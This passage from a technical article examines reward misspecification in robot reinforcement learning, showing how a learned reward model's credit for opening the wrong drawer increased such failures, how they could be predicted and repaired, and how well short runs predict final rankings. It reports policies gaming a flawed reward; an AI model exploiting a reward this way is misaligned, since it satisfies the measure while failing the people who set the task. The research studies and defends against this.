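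In the researchers' main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They call opening the upper drawer instead a wrong-object failure. The starting policy had already partly learned the task through supervised training. The researchers trained it further on Robometer's scores and, for comparison, on the simulator's record of whether the robot completed the task. They then tested the resulting policies on a physical robot arm, a Franka Research 3, without more training.

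| Reward used for training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Physical robot: success | Physical robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Re-rendered Robometer (described below) | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

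Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. These failures rose in all five training runs, on average by 9.2 points (±3.8) more than with training on the simulator's record. RoboReward had a similar effect. On the physical robot, in 120 trials each, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 29 times, compared with 10 for the starting policy and 12 for the policies trained on the simulator's record. The difference between the two sets of trained policies is 14 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so its direction is more certain than its size.

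The usual accuracy check also missed the fault. Given a random success and a random failure by the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. For a success and a wrong-object failure, the figure was only 54%. Wrong-object failures made up 17% of all failures, and Robometer ranked successes above the rest about 91% of the time, so the overall figure is

$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85.$$

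The numerous easy cases hid the few difficult ones.

### A prediction from the starting policy's attempts

Luo and colleagues could predict the rise in wrong-object failures before training. Their method assumes that the program maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy under that objective makes an attempt $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

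where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $r$ the reward. For light training, $\beta$ is large and $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$. An outcome $c$ that starts with a share $p_0(c)$ of all attempts then has a share of about

$$p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[r\mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]}{\beta}\right).$$

The outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts, even if success receives a higher reward. On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. The remaining failures, in which the robot made little progress, must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt received the average reward for its outcome, the full formula with an illustrative value of $\beta = 0.5$ would raise success from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. The remaining failures would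 become less common.

To apply the check, an engineer runs the starting policy, labels the outcome of each attempt, and compares the average reward for each outcome. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run used 5,040. If no simulator is available, a person can label the attempts from video.

The right comparison depends on which behaviours replace one another. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube but chose between two cubes by their position, so stacking the wrong cube replaced stacking the right one. The researchers therefore compared those two outcomes instead of using the average for all attempts. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes from the second position. When the wrong cube was in that position, the researchers predicted more wrong stacks, and the rate of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no rise for two other arrangements,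 and in both the rate fell from 18% to zero.

The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. Guessing would get all seven right once in 128 tries if the studies were independent, but they shared tasks and starting policies.

The method has a serious limitation for an agent that starts at random. The formula multiplies an outcome's initial share, so it predicts that an outcome absent at the start will never occur. If a walker only twitches and falls at first, its behaviour doesn't show that the reward favours hopping backwards along the track. Luo and colleagues also note that training can create new behaviour, which the formula does not cover.

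### Repairing the reward by changing the picture

Robometer gave the robot credit for moving a drawer that the instruction had not named. To remove that credit, the researchers copied the simulator's state after each attempt, returned all unnamed objects to their starting positions, and re-rendered the images for Robometer to score. The average score for failures in which the robot moved the wrong object fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes hardly changed.

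Training on this re-rendered reward produced almost the same results as training on the simulator's record of completion. Compared with ordinary Robometer training, it reduced wrong-object failures on the physical robot by 13 ± 10 points and left success about the same. In the cube arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

Redrawing the images without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from the change in position. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged other drawers. The repair needs a simulator during training, but the finished policy can run on a physical robot without one.

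### Do short runs predict the final ranking of rewards?

Engineers often compare reward functions in short runs because full runs take too long. Ma and colleagues trained their racing agents for 300 epochs when choosing between rewards and for 1,500 when assessing the final choice. A full run took about ten days, so each short run saved roughly eight. They considered the short runs usually good enough for choosing between agents, although the agents had probably not finished learning. But they did not do full runs with the rejected rewards, so their results cannot show how often they discarded a better reward.

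*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence from six simulated control tasks that early performance can mislead. The system divides a training budget among reward functions written by a language model, with one agent per reward. It trains an agent for a hundredth of a normal run, then uses the task measure to choose which agent to train next. Selection rules that committed early to a leading reward did worse than a rule that kept checking the alternatives, which suggests that early leaders often lost their lead. But the rules that committed early still did much better than spending the budget on a full run for each candidate, so early results did help identify good rewards.

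The risk was clearer with more candidates. On the four-legged Ant, the researchers tested up to 96 rewards with a budget equal to 15 full runs. Split evenly among 96 rewards, that budget gives each about 16% of a full run. The rule that took longer to settle on a reward consistently found an effective one. The rules that settled sooner depended more on luck and on average did not beat the reward written by human experts.

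These experiments compare decision rules and do not measure the probability that the better of two rewards in a short run is also better in a full one. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) measured something similar for searches in which language models look for better solutions to a problem. After 10% of a search, the rank correlation with final results ranged from 0 to 0.47. By halfway, it exceeded 0.70 in 11 of 12 cases. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the early order of two searches matches their final order about two times in three at a correlation of 0.47, and about three times in four at 0.70. The halfway correlations are higher partly because the study tracked the best score so far, which can never fall. The searches did not involve reinforcement learning, so these numbers may not apply to rewards.

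Research on other design choices is mixed. *Designing Network Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2024) used the first 10,000 training rewards to predict which designs would finish in the top 1%. This worked better than the four other methods it tested, though only about 20 of the roughly 2,000 designs were in that group. The designs differed in what the agent observed or in its network, not in the reward function.

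Even with the same reward function, a higher training reward may not mean better learning. *CircuitLens* (2026) trained language models on different selections of problems and found a correlation of −0.18 between training reward and later test accuracy. The selection with the lowest training reward, 0.265, led to the best accuracy on two of the tests. Hard problems lower the training reward whether or not the model learns from them. This is another reason to compare short runs by the task measure, ideally on the same test cases for every agent.

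An engineer can also save time by making the task easier instead of the run shorter. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for Physics-based Character Animation* (2021) found that some good body designs for simulated walkers did worse than others early in training. Rankings on an easier version of the task agreed better with rankings on the full task than early rankings did. An easier task could mislead an engineer who is comparing rewards instead of body designs, because a track without pits, for example, would hardly test the penalty for falling.

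### Diagnosis on unfamiliar programs

Experienced engineers often recognise a fault because they have seen a similar training curve before. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* tested how well such patterns carry over to new programs. It used 5,542 records of training runs from 38 real Stack Overflow programs, with a fault inserted into each run. The programs contained ordinary feed-forward, recurrent and convolutional networks, and the faults affected things such as the layers, hyperparameters, loss function or optimiser. None was a reward fault, so the results apply to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

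A simple classifier used the first five epochs of each run to choose among four types of fault. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier's accuracy was 46.9% when it had been trained on other runs of the same program. On programs it had not been trained on, its accuracy fell to 27.9% (95% interval 23.2% to 31.9%), which may be no better than chance. The accuracy of two existing diagnostic tools that use a more flexible classifier fell from above 65% to 32%.

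Much of the apparent skill on familiar programs came from recognising the program. In 62% of cases, a classifier could identify from the same early measurements which of the 38 programs had produced a run, compared with 2.6% by chance. In another test, with six types of fault, shuffling the fault labels within each program so that they no longer matched the faults lowered accuracy only from 47% to 41%. If most faulty runs of one program involve its layers, a classifier can do well by recognising the program and always predicting a layer fault.

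Among the tools with fixed rules, AutoTrainer found at least one warning sign in 94% of the runs and DeepDiagnosis found one in all of them, whatever the fault. A warning that appears equally often with every fault has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it cannot help an engineer choose between causes.

Classifiers were better at detecting that a run had become unstable. Given one unstable and one stable run from unfamiliar programs, a classifier that used ordinary measurements from the first epoch ranked the unstable run as riskier about 92% of the time. Adding measurements of the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights raised this to 98%. However, 96% of the unstable runs had exploded during that first epoch, so the classifier was mostly detecting failures that had already happened.
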